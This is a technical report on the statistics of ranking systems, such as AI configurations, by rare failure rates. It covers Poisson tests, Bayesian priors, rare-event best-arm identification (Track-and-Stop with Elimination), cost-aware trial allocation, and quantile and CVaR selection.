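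Engineers at Microsoft use the coin-toss test to check whether new software makes cloud machines fail more often. *Breaking hypothesis testing for failure rates* (Pandey, Dang and colleagues, 2020) describes it as the uniformly most powerful one-sided test for two Poisson rates, meaning that no other test with the same false-alarm rate detects a difference more often. In practice it loses some power because failures come in whole numbers. With 24 failures, a 16 to 8 split has a p-value of 7.6% and a 17 to 7 split has 3.2%, so a test meant to have a 5% false-alarm rate actually has a rate of 3.2%. If one system is twice as risky as the other, 24 failures then give a significant result only 42% of the time. *Practical Valid Inferences for the Two-Sample Binomial Problem* (2019) finds that exact tests that don't fix the total number of failures, as this one does, usually have more power than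 Fisher's.

### Why better allocation cannot rescue the count

An adaptive procedure could move trials towards the systems that are hardest to tell apart. Ahn and Kim (2023), in *Risk-Sensitive Ordinal Optimization*, show how little this can achieve when failures are very rare. In their set-up, system i produces a random loss, and it fails if the loss exceeds a threshold ν. Its failure rate is pᵢ(ν). The aim is to find the safest system, b, by counting failures in T trials, divided among the systems in fixed proportions α. For large T, the probability of a false selection shrinks roughly as

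e^(−ρT)

where the decay rate ρ depends on the proportions and the failure rates. A tester who somehow knew all the failure rates could choose the proportions that make ρ as large as possible.

Their Theorem 1 states that if the safest system's failure rate becomes negligible relative to that of its closest rival as the threshold rises, then even the largest achievable ρ goes to zero. Under this condition, the ratio between the two rates grows without limit. Larger ratios are easier to detect when the expected number of failures stays the same, but here that number changes as the threshold rises.

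The proof starts from the inequality

ρ ≤ α_b · q_b + αᵢ · qᵢ, where q = −ln(1 − p)

for every rival i. The right-hand side has a simple meaning: e raised to −T times it is the probability that neither b nor rival i fails in any of its trials. In that event the tester has nothing to go on, so the error cannot shrink faster than the chance of this happening. When p is small, q is almost equal to p. The two proportions add up to at most 1, so ρ is at most about the failure rate of the closest rival. Multiplied by T, that is the number of failures the tester would expect after spending the entire budget on this one rival.

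The argument doesn't really need the theorem's condition, since every failure rate goes to zero as the threshold rises. It also works for finding the worst system, where ρ is at most about that system's failure rate.

Ahn and Kim illustrate the theorem with simulations of ten systems. In one version, losses follow exponential distributions with a mean of 2 for the safest system and 3 for the other nine. In the other, losses are normal with the same means, and each standard deviation equals the mean. The thresholds run from 6 to 11 and the budgets from 1,000 to 4,000 trials, with the best allocation of trials for each threshold. In both versions, the error falls more slowly with additional trials when the threshold is higher.

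In the normal case, at a threshold of 6, the safest system fails in 2.3% of trials and the others in 15.9%, a ratio of 7. At a threshold of 11, the rates are about 3.4 in a million and 0.38%, a ratio of more than 1,100. Yet if the tester divides 4,000 trials equally among the ten systems at the higher threshold, each of the nine riskier systems has about a 22% chance of showing no failures. There is about an 89% chance that at least one of them shows none, which would usually tie it with the safest system.

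In *Data-Driven Sequential Sampling for Tail Risk Mitigation*, Ahn and Kim (2025) consider heavy-tailed losses, in which extreme values are relatively common, and let the threshold rise with the budget. If it rises so fast that the expected number of failures from the safest system's closest rival goes to zero despite the growing budget, the probability that counting failures selects the wrong system goes to 1, with ties treated as errors.

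### What a prior adds

Bayesian methods can rank two systems even if neither has failed. The tester starts with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what they believe about the failure rate before the test. The usual choice is a Beta distribution with parameters a and b, which has a mean of a/(a + b). After k failures in n trials, the updated distribution is again a Beta distribution, with a mean of

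(a + k) / (a + b + n)

Suppose a tester suspects that configuration C, which can browse the web and run code, is more dangerous than A. They set the prior mean failure rate at 1 in 1,000 for C (a = 1, b = 999) and 1 in 10,000 for A (a = 1, b = 9,999). Before any trials, the probability that C has the higher failure rate is about 91%. After 1,000 trials of each with no failures, the estimated rates are 1 in 2,000 for C and 1 in 11,000 for A, and the probability that C is worse is about 85%. After 100,000 trials of each with no failures, that probability is about 52%.

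So the ordering comes entirely from the prior, and clean trials only weaken it. If the systems had identical priors and equal numbers of clean trials, the probability would stay at 50%.

The choice of prior still matters when there are only a few failures. *Bayesian index of superiority and the p-value of the conditional test* (Doi, 2016) gives formulas for the probability that one Poisson rate is higher than another. With three failures for D and none for A, a uniform prior gives a 93.8% probability that D is worse. Jeffreys' prior, another common default that puts more weight on rates near zero, gives 96.7%. A third default, with a density proportional to one over the rate, gives no valid answer because A's count of zero leaves a distribution whose total probability is infinite.

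A prior is easier to defend if it rests on data. Doi describes one that includes results from earlier tests but gives them less weight. If an earlier version of C failed 4 times in 10,000 trials and the tester gives those trials half weight, they count as 2 failures in 5,000. The earlier results can be evidence for a ranking if the new version resembles the old one. The tester should report the ranking with and without them, so readers can see how much of the result comes from the new trials.

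### Deciding whether to count

Before spending the budget, the company can estimate how many failures the worst system will produce by multiplying the number of trials it can afford per system by a plausible failure rate for that system. The rate may come from a small pilot test or an earlier version. If the pilot finds no failures, the rule of three gives an optimistic estimate. After 1,000 trials without a failure, it suggests a rate of at most 0.003, so another 5,000 trials should produce no more than about 15 failures. If even 15 failures would be too few, comparing the systems by counting failures is unlikely to work.

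The following limits are for two systems whose rates differ by a factor of two.

| Expected failures in the riskier system | What to do |
|---|---|
| About 50 or more | Count failures; the difference will probably be significant |
| About 15 to 50 | Count failures; the ranking will probably be right but may not be significant |
| Fewer than 15, but the tester can make failures more common and correct for it | Use importance sampling |
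| Fewer than 15, and failures stay too rare even then | Extrapolate from less extreme outputs |

Importance sampling draws from a distribution in which failures are more common and then reweights the results. Ahn and Kim left it out of their 2023 study because it usually needs tuning for each problem, which they thought was often impractical. Instead, they extrapolated from ordinary losses by estimating a parameter that governs each system's tail. Unlike counting failures, this requires graded losses and an assumption about the shape of the tail.

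If the company thinks its worst configuration fails about once in 100,000 outputs, 1,000 trials give it a 1% chance of seeing even one failure. It would do better to use those trials for one of the other two methods.

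## Allocating trials when each output either fails or does not

A company that can run enough trials to count failures must still divide them among its systems. The best division and the total number of trials needed depend on which system it wants to find. Identifying the safest of three systems can take about sixty times as many trials as identifying the worst. But if the two riskiest systems have similar failure rates, identifying the worst can take more trials than identifying the safest.

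Bhattacharjee and Juneja (2024), in *Selecting the Safest Design in Rare Event Settings*, study how to find the safest system using simulation models, such as those of nuclear power plants, electrical grids and insurers' cash flows. Each run either ends in a catastrophic failure or doesn't. In this fixed-confidence setting, the aim is to identify the design with the lowest failure rate while keeping the chance of a mistake below a chosen δ. Crain (2013), in *Optimal Allocation and Splitting Among Designs in Rare Event Simulation*, had already developed selection algorithms for failure probabilities of about one in a million or less. Bhattacharjee and Juneja work out how the smallest possible number of trials depends on the failure rates.

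### The fewest trials that could suffice

Number the systems from safest to worst, so that system 1 has the lowest failure rate, p₁, system 2 has the next lowest, p₂, and so on. On average, any fixed-confidence procedure needs at least

T = ln(1 / (2.4δ)) / V

trials in total, where

V = max over w of min over i of min over x of { w₁ · KL(p₁, x) + wᵢ · KL(pᵢ, x) }

Garivier and Kaufmann (2016), in *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence*, proved this bound for finding the system with the highest mean, and it works the same way for finding the one with the lowest.

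To show that system 1 is the safest, the trials must rule out every set of failure rates under which another system, i, is just as safe. The set that is hardest to reject gives both systems the same rate x and leaves the other rates unchanged. This x is the average of the two true rates, weighted by the number of trials each system gets. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, measures how much evidence each trial provides against this set, so the expression in braces is the average evidence per trial when system 1 gets a share w₁ of the trials and system i gets wᵢ.

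The procedure has to rule out every rival, so the minimum over i selects the comparison with the least evidence. The maximum over w selects the split of trials that makes the weakest comparison as strong as possible. Garivier and Kaufmann show that all comparisons are equally strong at the best split. The numerator is the total evidence the procedure needs, about 2.1 for a 5% error probability and 3.7 for 1%.

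Kaufmann and colleagues earlier derived a limit that applies to one rival at a time. This bound is stricter because a single split of the trials has to work against all rivals at once, and because it includes the trials spent on the safest system itself.

### Why the second-safest system sets the cost

Bhattacharjee and Juneja explain their main result with three systems called High, Middle and Low, which fail once in 10,000 trials, once in a million and once in 10 billion. A tester who doesn't know these rates starts by running all three equally often. After some tens of thousands of trials each, High has failed often enough to rule it out. After a few million each, Middle has failed a few times and Low has not failed at all, so the tester can name Low as the safest without running the 10 billion trials it would take to see it fail.

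The bound gives the same answer. For rare failures, KL(p, x) is close to

p · ln(p / x) − p + x

Bhattacharjee, Vijayan and Juneja (2023), in *Best arm identification in rare events*, use the same approximation for a related problem, in which rewards are rare but large and the aim is to find the most profitable option. If p₁ is negligible, the expression in braces for system 2 becomes

w₂ · p₂ · ln( (w₁ + w₂) / w₂ )

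Systems 1 and 2 get nearly all the trials, so w₁ + w₂ is close to 1. The expression is then largest when w₂ is 1/e, or about 37%, which makes V equal to p₂/e. The bound becomes

T ≈ e · ln(1 / (2.4δ)) / p₂

At a 5% error probability, this is about 5.8/p₂. Middle's failure rate is one in a million, so the tester needs at least 5.8 million trials. About 3.65 million go to Low, 2.12 million to Middle and 3,000 to High.

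The formula no longer includes Low's failure rate, so making Low a thousand times safer would hardly change the number of trials needed. Making Middle ten times safer would multiply that number by ten. Bhattacharjee and Juneja prove that the number of trials is of order 1/p₂ as failures become rarer, including when several systems are about as risky as the second-safest and when the two safest systems have rates of the same order. In the latter case, the factor multiplying 1/p₂ grows as the two rates approach each other. *Rare Events in Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (Bhattacharjee, 2026), the abstract of a thesis talk, restates the result.

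Trials can identify the safest system without establishing how safe it is. After 3.65 million trials of Low without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1 in 1.2 million on its failure rate. This bound is slightly below Middle's true failure rate but about 8,000 times Low's true rate.

### The worst system can be much cheaper to find

Bhattacharjee and Juneja do not analyse the search for the worst system. Garivier and Kaufmann's bound covers it, because a failure rate is a mean and the worst system has the highest mean, but they do not work out what the bound implies for rare failures. The derivation and figures that follow are this report's own application of that bound.

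Let the worst system have failure rate q and a share w of the trials, and suppose that its rivals almost never fail. Against a rival with share wᵢ, the evidence per trial is

w · q · ln( (w + wᵢ) / w )

This has the same form as before, with q in place of p₂. The rivals are all alike, so each gets an equal share of the remaining trials. The best w then depends only on the number of systems, and the number of trials needed is always proportional to 1/q.

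| Systems compared | Share of trials for the worst | Minimum trials at 5% error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37% | 5.8 / q |
| 3 | 30% | 9.1 / q |
| 4 | 27% | 12.2 / q |

High fails once in 10,000 trials, so finding it among the three systems takes at least 91,000 trials if the other two never fail. With their actual failure rates, it takes about 95,000. High gets roughly 29,000 of these trials and fails about three times, while Middle and Low get a little over 30,000 each and probably won't fail.

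Finding the safest system takes about sixty times as many trials as finding the worst, because the tester has to see every other system fail, including one that fails only once in a million trials. To find the worst, the tester only has to see one system fail repeatedly while the others do not fail over a similar number of trials.

With two systems, finding the worst is the same task as finding the safest. The riskier system is both the worst and the second-safest, so if the other system is much safer, both formulas give 5.8 divided by the riskier system's failure rate.

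### When the advantage disappears

Finding the worst system takes few trials only when it is far worse than the rest. If High stays at 1 in 10,000 and Low at 1 in 10 billion while Middle's failure rate rises towards High's, the bound gives these minimum numbers of trials at a 5% error probability.

| Middle's failure rate | To find the worst | To find the safest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 95,000 | 5.8 million |
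| 1 in 100,000 | 124,000 | 580,000 |
| 5 in 100,000 | 520,000 | 125,000 |
| 9 in 100,000 | 16 million | 81,000 |

In the last row, finding the worst system takes about 200 times as many trials as finding the safest. High and Middle both fail often enough that the tester can rule them out as the safest fairly quickly, but telling which is worse takes hundreds of failures from each. If the two highest rates are close and differ by Δ, the minimum is about 17q/Δ² trials, so halving the gap quadruples the number of trials needed.

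Few companies would need to know whether a system fails 9 or 10 times in 100,000. The tester can avoid most of the trials by accepting any system within a stated margin of the worst, instead of requiring the worst itself. The tester could also name the two worst systems as a pair. With three systems, this is the same as naming the safest, and it takes 81,000 trials instead of 16 million.

### From the bound to a procedure

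The bound assumes that the tester knows the failure rates, which the test is supposed to find. Garivier and Kaufmann's Track-and-Stop procedure estimates the rates from the trials so far, calculates the split that would be best if the estimates were correct, and gives the next trial to the system furthest below its share. OCBA can abandon a system after an unlucky start. To avoid this, Track-and-Stop also gives every system at least roughly √t of the first t trials.

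The procedure stops when an index has passed a threshold for every rival. For two systems a and b with Nₐ and N_b trials and observed failure rates rₐ and r_b, the index is

Z = Nₐ · KL(rₐ, r) + N_b · KL(r_b, r)

where r is the failure rate of their combined trials. It is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, and it measures how much better two separate rates explain the results than one shared rate does. With K systems, Garivier and Kaufmann prove that a threshold of

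ln( 2t(K − 1) / δ )

keeps the error probability at or below δ for yes-or-no outcomes, however the tester divides the trials.

The company's results show how cautious this threshold is. D had three failures in 1,000 trials and A had none, so their index is about 2.1. The threshold for four systems after 4,000 trials is about 13.1, which D would have passed only with at least 19 failures to A's none. A lead of 5 to 0 was significant under the coin-toss test, but that test is valid only for one comparison chosen in advance and one look at the results. Track-and-Stop has to remain valid when the tester checks after every trial and compares every system with the leader. Garivier and Kaufmann's simulations suggest that even a threshold of ln((ln t + 1)/δ) is too cautious in practice, although they had no proof for it. That threshold would be about 5.2 after 4,000 trials, and a lead of 8 to 0 would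 pass it.

Bhattacharjee and Juneja found that rare failures make plain Track-and-Stop hard to use. The estimated rates are worthless until failures appear, and the tester has to recalculate the best split again and again. Recalculating after large batches saves effort, but a large batch may also waste thousands of trials on a system that fails often. Their version, Track and Stop with Elimination, therefore works in stages:

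1. Run 10 trials of every system. If none fails, run 100 more of each, then 1,000 more, and so on, until at least one failure appears.
2. Take the system with the lowest observed failure rate as the candidate for the safest, choosing arbitrarily among ties. Calculate the index between this candidate and each system with a higher observed rate, and eliminate any system whose index exceeds the threshold.
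3. Stop sampling any system that has failed more than 20 times, even if the index has not yet eliminated it. Among the others, give systems without failures batches ten times as large as those that have failed. Keep updating the candidate and the indices until no more than one remaining system has a clean record.
4. In the final stage, calculate the best split among the remaining systems, including any paused after 20 failures. Give the next batch to the system furthest below its share, and repeat until only one system is left.

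The tenfold growth lets a tester who knows nothing about the failure rates reach batches of a million in six rounds. The pause keeps the tester from running large batches on High while waiting for Middle to fail. Bhattacharjee and Juneja call 20 a reasonable number but say that more analysis could improve it.

### Why the best split can show no failures

When the goal is to find the safest system, the theoretical optimum gives High, the riskiest of the three, only about 3,000 of the 5.8 million trials. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, High would fail 0.3 times on average in those trials, and there is a 74% chance that it would not fail. A tester who followed this plan exactly would therefore usually have no evidence against High.

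The bound allows this because it constrains only the average amount of evidence. Low has millions of trials, so a single failure of High would be strong evidence that the two differ, worth about 7.1 on the scale where the tester needs 2.1. High is expected to fail 0.3 times, so the average evidence is the required 2.1. But the tester sees a failure of High only about a quarter of the time and otherwise gets almost no evidence.

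Bhattacharjee and Juneja warn that the optimum is therefore a poor guide for the riskier systems, and their algorithm deliberately gives them more trials. They attribute the problem to a small δ, but their formulas imply that a smaller δ raises the expected number of failures. At a δ of one in a million, High's expected number of failures would be about 1.8 instead of 0.3. The number is small because the gap between High's failure rate and Middle's is wide.

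Giving High 30,000 trials instead of 3,000 would correct the plan. It would raise High's expected failures to three and add less than 0.5% to the total number of trials.

Middle has a similar problem that takes more trials to fix. Its expected number of failures is 2.12, so there is a 12% chance that it shows none and ties with Low. Breaking the tie at random would name the wrong system about 6% of the time, which already exceeds the permitted 5%. The bound is a minimum, and a real procedure needs more trials. With the threshold that Garivier and Kaufmann proved, even a tester who used the best split from the start would need about 61 million trials to find the safest of the three systems and 810,000 to find the worst, each roughly nine to ten times the bound.

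### Reversing the search

To find the worst system, a tester can keep the index and the threshold. Garivier and Kaufmann's proof limits the chance that any system ever beats the true leader by more than the threshold, so it also allows the tester to eliminate systems along the way. The other steps need changes:

- The candidate is now the system with the highest observed failure rate. The tester eliminates systems whose observed rates are lower once their index against the candidate passes the threshold.
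- Systems without failures should no longer get batches ten times as large. Those batches are there to make every system but one fail, which is unnecessary when looking for the worst.
- The pause after 20 failures would now affect the leading candidate. That is acceptable while cleaner systems catch up, but if two or more systems have passed 20 failures and the index can't separate them, the tester should go straight to the final stage.
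- The best split in the final stage has to come from the bound for the highest failure rate.

A system can then be ruled out even if it has never failed. If the candidate has k failures and the threshold is 18, a rival with no failures is ruled out once it has had more than e^(18/k) − 1 times as many trials as the candidate. That is about five times as many if the candidate has 10 failures, one and a half times as many if it has 20, and 0.8 times as many if it has 30.

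Suppose D's true failure rate is 3 in 1,000 and the company's other three configurations almost never fail. The formula for four systems gives a minimum of about 4,100 trials, slightly more than the company's 4,000. With the proven threshold, the company would need about 29,000 trials, so its budget is too small for a guaranteed answer even in this favourable case.

### What the experiments test

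Bhattacharjee and Juneja tried their algorithm for finding the safest system on simple simulated systems. Each has four independent components and fails only if all four fail. The three scenarios correspond to the cases in their theory, with failure rates of roughly these sizes:

| Scenario | Approximate failure rates | Average running time |
|---|---|---|
| Safest and second-safest both stand apart | 1 in 1 million, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100 | 0.2 seconds |
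| Two systems tie for second-safest | 1 in 100 million, two at 1 in 1 million, 1 in 10,000 | 1.3 seconds |
| The two safest are of similar risk | two at 1 in 1 million, 1 in 10,000 | 53.2 seconds |

The table gives rates only to the nearest order of magnitude, so systems listed together may have different rates. The algorithm identified the safest system in every run and, as intended, gave the riskiest systems somewhat more trials than the theoretical optimum.

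Bhattacharjee and Juneja ran the algorithm 1/δ times for each permitted error probability δ, or 20 times for a δ of 5%. It made no errors, but an algorithm that erred with probability exactly δ would also make none in that many runs about 37% of the time. By the rule of three, the results show only that the error probability is probably below 3δ. The guarantee rests mainly on the proof, which Bhattacharjee and Juneja omit as standard.

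Their theory of how many trials are needed also describes only what happens as failure rates approach zero, and they claim that the algorithm matches the lower bound only up to a constant factor. A factor of ten makes little difference to a simulation that runs for 0.2 seconds, but it matters a great deal for a language model, where someone must generate and judge every output. Angell and colleagues drew about 3.1 million answers from each model they tested, so a large automated test could run the 810,000 trials for finding High, but 61 million would be a much bigger undertaking.

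The closest work on language models divides trials among prompts or scenarios instead of among systems. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) measures how often models refuse requests and chooses each prompt based on what is still uncertain. On JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, its greedy method used 54–84% fewer trials than cycling through the prompts in order, for refusal thresholds up to 0.8. The method can also compare two systems, but a refusal rate is much easier to estimate than a rate of one in a million. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) looks for high-impact failures of language-model agents by concentrating trials on particular scenarios, and notes that earlier work on finding rare failures, such as software fuzzing, did not study such agents.

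If a company runs more trials on scenarios where C tends to fail, C's raw failure count no longer reflects its failure rate in normal use. The guarantees for comparing systems assume independent trials from a fixed distribution, so the tester should draw a fresh query for every trial, from the same distribution for every system.

### When some trials cost more

Testing C, which browses the web and runs code, may take much longer than testing A. Bhattacharjee and Juneja include such differences by letting w stand for shares of spending instead of shares of trials. If one trial of system i costs cᵢ on average, the expression in braces becomes

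(w₁ / c₁) · KL(p₁, x) + (wᵢ / cᵢ) · KL(pᵢ, x)

and T becomes the minimum total cost. Expensive systems then get relatively fewer trials.

Kanarios, Zhang and Ying (2024), in *Cost Aware Best Arm Identification*, show that for two systems with normally distributed scores and equal variances, the best number of trials for each is inversely proportional to the square root of its cost per trial. A system that costs 100 times as much per trial as the other therefore gets a tenth as many trials. Their algorithm also estimates average costs during testing, which helps when an agent's sessions vary in length.

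In the paper's example, three options have average rewards of 1.5, 1 and 0.5 and costs per trial of 1, 0.1 and 0.01. A procedure that ignores costs gives them 46%, 46% and 8% of the trials, while the cost-aware procedure gives them 23%, 72% and 5%. The middle option gets more trials because it has a low cost and is a close rival to the best. The lowest-cost option gets fewer because it is easy to rule out.

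The square-root rule is only approximate for rare failures, and it somewhat understates how much the best split changes when one system costs more per trial. When one system fails far more often than the other and their trials cost the same, the best split is about 1.7 trials of the safer system for each trial of the riskier one. If the riskier system costs ten times as much per trial, the best ratio rises to 7.2, and the total cost is about 30% lower than with the 1.7 split. If the safer system costs ten times as much instead, the best ratio falls to about 0.5, and the saving is about 19%.

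Bhattacharjee and Juneja's published formula for this case needs one correction. When the safest system is much safer than the second-safest, their theorem sets an expression equal to c₁ · c₂, where c₁ is the safest system's cost per trial, but the equations in their appendix give c₂ alone. The two agree only if c₁ is 1, so a tester can either use c₂ or measure all costs in units of c₁.

Estimates of the resources each trial needs should include judging the output as well as generating it. If people review every output and spend an hour on each of C's long sessions but a minute on each of A's answers, a trial of C takes about 60 times as much review time as a trial of A, even if the computing costs are similar.

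## Selecting on quantiles and conditional value-at-risk

With yes-or-no labels, an output that nearly meets the company's definition of a catastrophe counts the same as a harmless one. If reviewers grade every output for severity from 0 to 100, near misses count too, and the company can rank its configurations by a quantile or by CVaR. But at extreme levels, both measures still depend on a few outputs.

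### Estimating the two measures

A tester sorts the n severity scores from lowest to highest. The sample quantile at level α is the score at position αn, with αn rounded up to a whole number. The sample CVaR is the average of the highest (1 − α)n scores. With 5,000 outputs, the sample 99.9% quantile is the sixth-highest score and the 99.9% CVaR is the average of the top five.

For large n and continuous scores, the sample quantile is approximately normal around the true one. Shin, Broadie and Zeevi (2022), in *Practical Nonparametric Sampling Strategies for Quantile-based Ordinal Optimization*, build their method on its variance:

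α(1 − α) / (n · f²)

Here f is the density at the quantile, which is the share of outputs per point of severity. Because sampling is random, the share of sampled outputs below the true quantile varies around α. Dividing this error in the share by f converts it to an error in severity. An error of 0.1 percentage points in the share moves the estimate by 0.1 points of severity if 1% of outputs fall within each point near the quantile, but by 10 points if only 0.01% do.

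The density can also be zero. Suppose 99.1% of a system's outputs score below 20 and the other 0.9% score above 80. The true 99% quantile is below 20. In a test of 5,000 outputs, however, there is about a 20% chance that more than 50 score above 80, which puts the sample quantile above 80.

CVaR is less sensitive to gaps. Prashanth, Jagannathan and Kolla (2019), in *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation*, split its estimation error into two parts. One is the error in the average excess over the true quantile, and the other comes from misplacing the quantile and shrinks faster. Their formula implies a large-sample variance of about

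(s² + α · m²) / (n(1 − α))

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the amounts by which tail outputs exceed the quantile. The density drops out because outputs that a small error moves into or out of the tail score close to the quantile anyway. The denominator is the expected number of outputs in the tail. If the excesses follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 points and the tail holds five outputs, the standard error is about 4.5 points for the quantile and 6.3 for CVaR.

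Five outputs are too few to make either formula reliable. Without assuming a shape for the tail, a tester with 5,000 outputs can say with 96% confidence only that the 99.9% quantile lies between the tenth-highest score and the highest. With the company's 1,000 outputs per configuration, there is a 37% chance that none of a configuration's scores exceeds its true 99.9% quantile, and then even the highest score underestimates it.

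Prashanth and colleagues estimate CVaR by adding up all scores at or above the sample quantile and dividing by n(1 − α), which is correct for the continuous scores they assume. On a scale with few steps, many outputs can share the quantile's score, and the sum then includes too many of them. For the earlier systems A and B, this formula would give A a 99% CVaR of 2.1 instead of 1.10 and leave B's at 1.50, so A would wrongly appear to have the worse tail. Averaging exactly the highest n(1 − α) scores avoids the error.

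### How quantile selection developed

Researchers began by adapting procedures for comparing normally distributed means. *Using quantiles in ranking and selection procedures* (Bekki, Fowler and colleagues, 2007) aimed to compare factories by a quantile of cycle time, the time a product spends in production. Estimating a quantile by sorting the samples requires a lot of data storage, and nobody had shown that estimates made without sorting are normally distributed. According to Shin and colleagues, Bekki and colleagues modified a two-stage indifference-zone procedure by dividing the samples into batches and averaging the batches' quantile estimates, because such averages are close to normal.

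Batching doesn't work for extreme quantiles. If a tester divides 5,000 outputs into ten batches of 500, the sample 99.9% quantile of each batch is its highest score. The average of these ten scores is not an estimate of the 99.9% quantile, and adding more batches of the same size wouldn't fix this.

In 2010, Demet Batur and Fred Choobineh published another two-stage procedure, which compares systems on a set of quantiles instead of a single one. *Selecting the Best Alternative Based on Its Quantile* (Batur and Choobineh, 2021) presents two sequential procedures, one of which allows for equivalent alternatives.

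Pasupathy, Szechtman and Yücesan (2010), in *Selecting Small Quantiles*, dropped the normal approximation and worked out how fast the chance of a wrong selection shrinks. A sample quantile is too high or too low only if the wrong number of outputs fall on one side of some score x, and each output either does or doesn't fall there. For a system with a share F(x) of its outputs at or below x, the chance that its sample quantile ends up on the wrong side of x therefore shrinks roughly as

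e^(−n · KL(α, F(x)))

with the same divergence that governs failure counts. Finding the best split of trials from this formula means solving three optimisation problems nested inside each other. Pasupathy and colleagues also give a simpler rule. The tester picks a severity c between the quantiles of the systems sought and those of the rest, and gives each system trials in inverse proportion to KL(α, F(c)).

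The formula also shows that graded scores add little at extreme quantiles. Suppose that 0.1% of the second-worst system's outputs exceed its 99.9% quantile, as they must if its scores are continuous, and that 0.2% of the worst system's outputs exceed the same score. Each output of the worst system then provides at most about 0.00031 units of evidence, the same as in the earlier comparison of failure rates of 0.1% and 0.2%. A sample quantile uses only the order of the scores, so comparing quantiles takes as many outputs as counting failures above a threshold.

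In 2021, Peng and colleagues published a Bayesian procedure that assumes scores are normally distributed. It switches between two algorithms to perform well with both small and large samples. Under normality, the mean and standard deviation determine every quantile, and all outputs help to estimate them. A tester therefore needs about one-fifteenth as many outputs for the 99.9% quantile as with the sample quantile. Shin and colleagues point out that the procedure's guarantee depends on normality, although Peng and colleagues also tried the procedure on other distributions.

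### Allocating a fixed budget by quantile

Shin and colleagues make no assumption about the family of distributions. They measure how well the trials separate the leader, system 1, from each rival i by

Gᵢ = (q₁ − qᵢ)² / { 2α(1 − α) · [ 1/(w₁f₁²) + 1/(wᵢfᵢ²) ] }

where q is the quantile, f the density there and w the share of trials. This is the squared gap between the two quantiles divided by twice the variance of its estimate, per trial. The best split makes the smallest Gᵢ as large as possible. Shin and colleagues prove that this split is nearly the best one for large budgets when the gap between the leading two systems is small.

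The fast version of their method needs no optimisation. To find the system with the highest quantile, it works as follows:

1. Run a fixed number of trials on every system.
2. Calculate each system's sample quantile and estimate the density there from the number of scores nearby. The system with the highest sample quantile is the leader.
3. If the leader's share of the trials is below √( sum over rivals of (wᵢfᵢ/f₁)² ), give it the next batch. Otherwise, give the batch to the rival with the smallest Gᵢ. If a rival ties with the leader, give it to whichever of the two has had fewer trials.
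4. Update the estimates and repeat until the budget runs out, then name the leader.

The rule in the third step is OCBA's rule for the leader, with the noise in each quantile in place of the noise in each average. It can change the allocation completely. For the four configurations whose 400 outputs OCBA divided by average severity, and assuming normal scores and known densities, the best split for the 99% quantile is:

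| Configuration | Average | 99% quantile | Trials by average | Trials by quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28 | 37.3 | 39 | 29 |
| B | 29 | 38.3 | 158 | 46 |
| C | 26 | 44.6 | 39 | 226 |
| D | 30 | 39.3 | 164 | 99 |

C has the lowest average but the highest 99% quantile, and it now gets more than half of the outputs instead of a tenth. A real test could not reproduce this split from the data, because with so few trials, the sample 99% quantile for each of A, B and D is just its highest score.

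In their main experiments, Shin and colleagues looked for the system with the highest 10% or 1% quantile among systems whose outputs were normally distributed with equal means. By symmetry, this is the same as finding the system with the lowest 90% or 99% quantile of severity. The four systems had standard deviations of 1, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 in the hard version and 1, 2, 3 and 4 in the easy one. For the 1% quantile, the budgets went up to 16,000 trials in the hard version and 1,400 in the easy one. They also tried 400 systems, but only for the 10% quantile.

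Their method made fewer errors than the alternatives in all of these cases. An equal split did very badly with 400 systems because it spent most of the trials on systems far from the best. A heuristic based on confidence intervals did worse than an equal split in three of the six cases. Another method estimated each system's entire distribution and used it to calculate the theoretically best split. That split is optimal in the limit, but the method performed poorly because the extra estimates added noise. It was also slow, taking about 9 seconds to choose each batch with 400 systems, compared with 0.01 seconds for the fast method.

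A separate version for discrete scores replaces the density with the slope of the observed distribution between the two quantiles. Shin and colleagues tested it on fine scales, such as whole numbers up to about 1,000. A five-step severity scale would often give several systems the same quantile, but their theory assumes that the best system's quantile is unique.

### The limit at extreme quantiles

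Ahn and Kim accept that these methods work well for moderate quantiles, but object that they are hardly usable for extreme ones because too few samples reach the tail. Their own theorem is about failure rates, but the rate Pasupathy and colleagues derived supports the objection. It implies that, if the ratio between the systems' tail shares is the same, each output provides about a tenth as much evidence at the 99.9% level as at the 99% level.

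The allocation rule also becomes less reliable. With 5,000 normally distributed scores and the smoothing that Shin and colleagues used, the density estimate at the 99.9% quantile depends mainly on six or seven outputs, and the rule squares that estimate. A chance gap in the scores near a system's sample quantile will make its quantile estimate seem very noisy, while a small cluster there will have the opposite effect.

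Whether the method is usable depends on the expected number of outputs beyond the quantile rather than on the level itself. In the experiments at the 1% level, an equal split of 16,000 trials would put about 40 outputs of each system beyond its quantile. An equal split of the company's 4,000 trials would put one output per system there at the 99.9% level, 10 at the 99% level and 50 at the 95% level. A company with a million automatically graded outputs could use the method at the 99.9% level if the judge's grades are reliable.

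### When the average gives the same ranking

If the systems belong to a single one-parameter exponential family, where Agrawal and colleagues showed that all three measures agree, a tester should rank them by the mean, because it takes far fewer outputs. If all scores are normal with the same known standard deviation, this is how many times as many outputs the tail measures need for the same reliability:

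| Measure | Outputs needed, relative to the mean |
|---|---|
| 99% quantile | 14 |
| 99% CVaR | 21 |
| 99.9% quantile | 88 |
| 99.9% CVaR | 145 |

Selecting on a tail measure is only worthwhile if the systems' distributions may differ in shape or spread. The company's systems are likely to differ in this way, since giving a model tools or removing its filter could make extreme outputs more common without changing ordinary ones. For example, a filter that blocks most of the severe outputs hardly affects average severity but removes much of the tail. The company can't detect such a difference from ordinary outputs, so it can't use them to confirm that the mean is enough.

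### Selecting with a guaranteed error probability

Agrawal and colleagues study fixed confidence for general distributions. They look for the system with the smallest tail measure, but the method also works for the largest if the two directions are swapped. Any procedure that errs with probability at most δ needs on average at least

ln(1 / (4δ)) / V

outputs. For the system with the largest CVaR,

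V = max over w of min over i of min over x of { w₁ · L(P₁, x) + wᵢ · U(Pᵢ, x) }

where P₁ is the worst system's distribution of scores and Pᵢ a rival's. L(P, x) is the smallest divergence between P and any permitted distribution with a CVaR of x or less, and U(P, x) is the same for a CVaR of x or more. As in Garivier and Kaufmann's bound for failure rates, the hardest case to rule out is a tie, which here means lowering one CVaR and raising the other until they meet.

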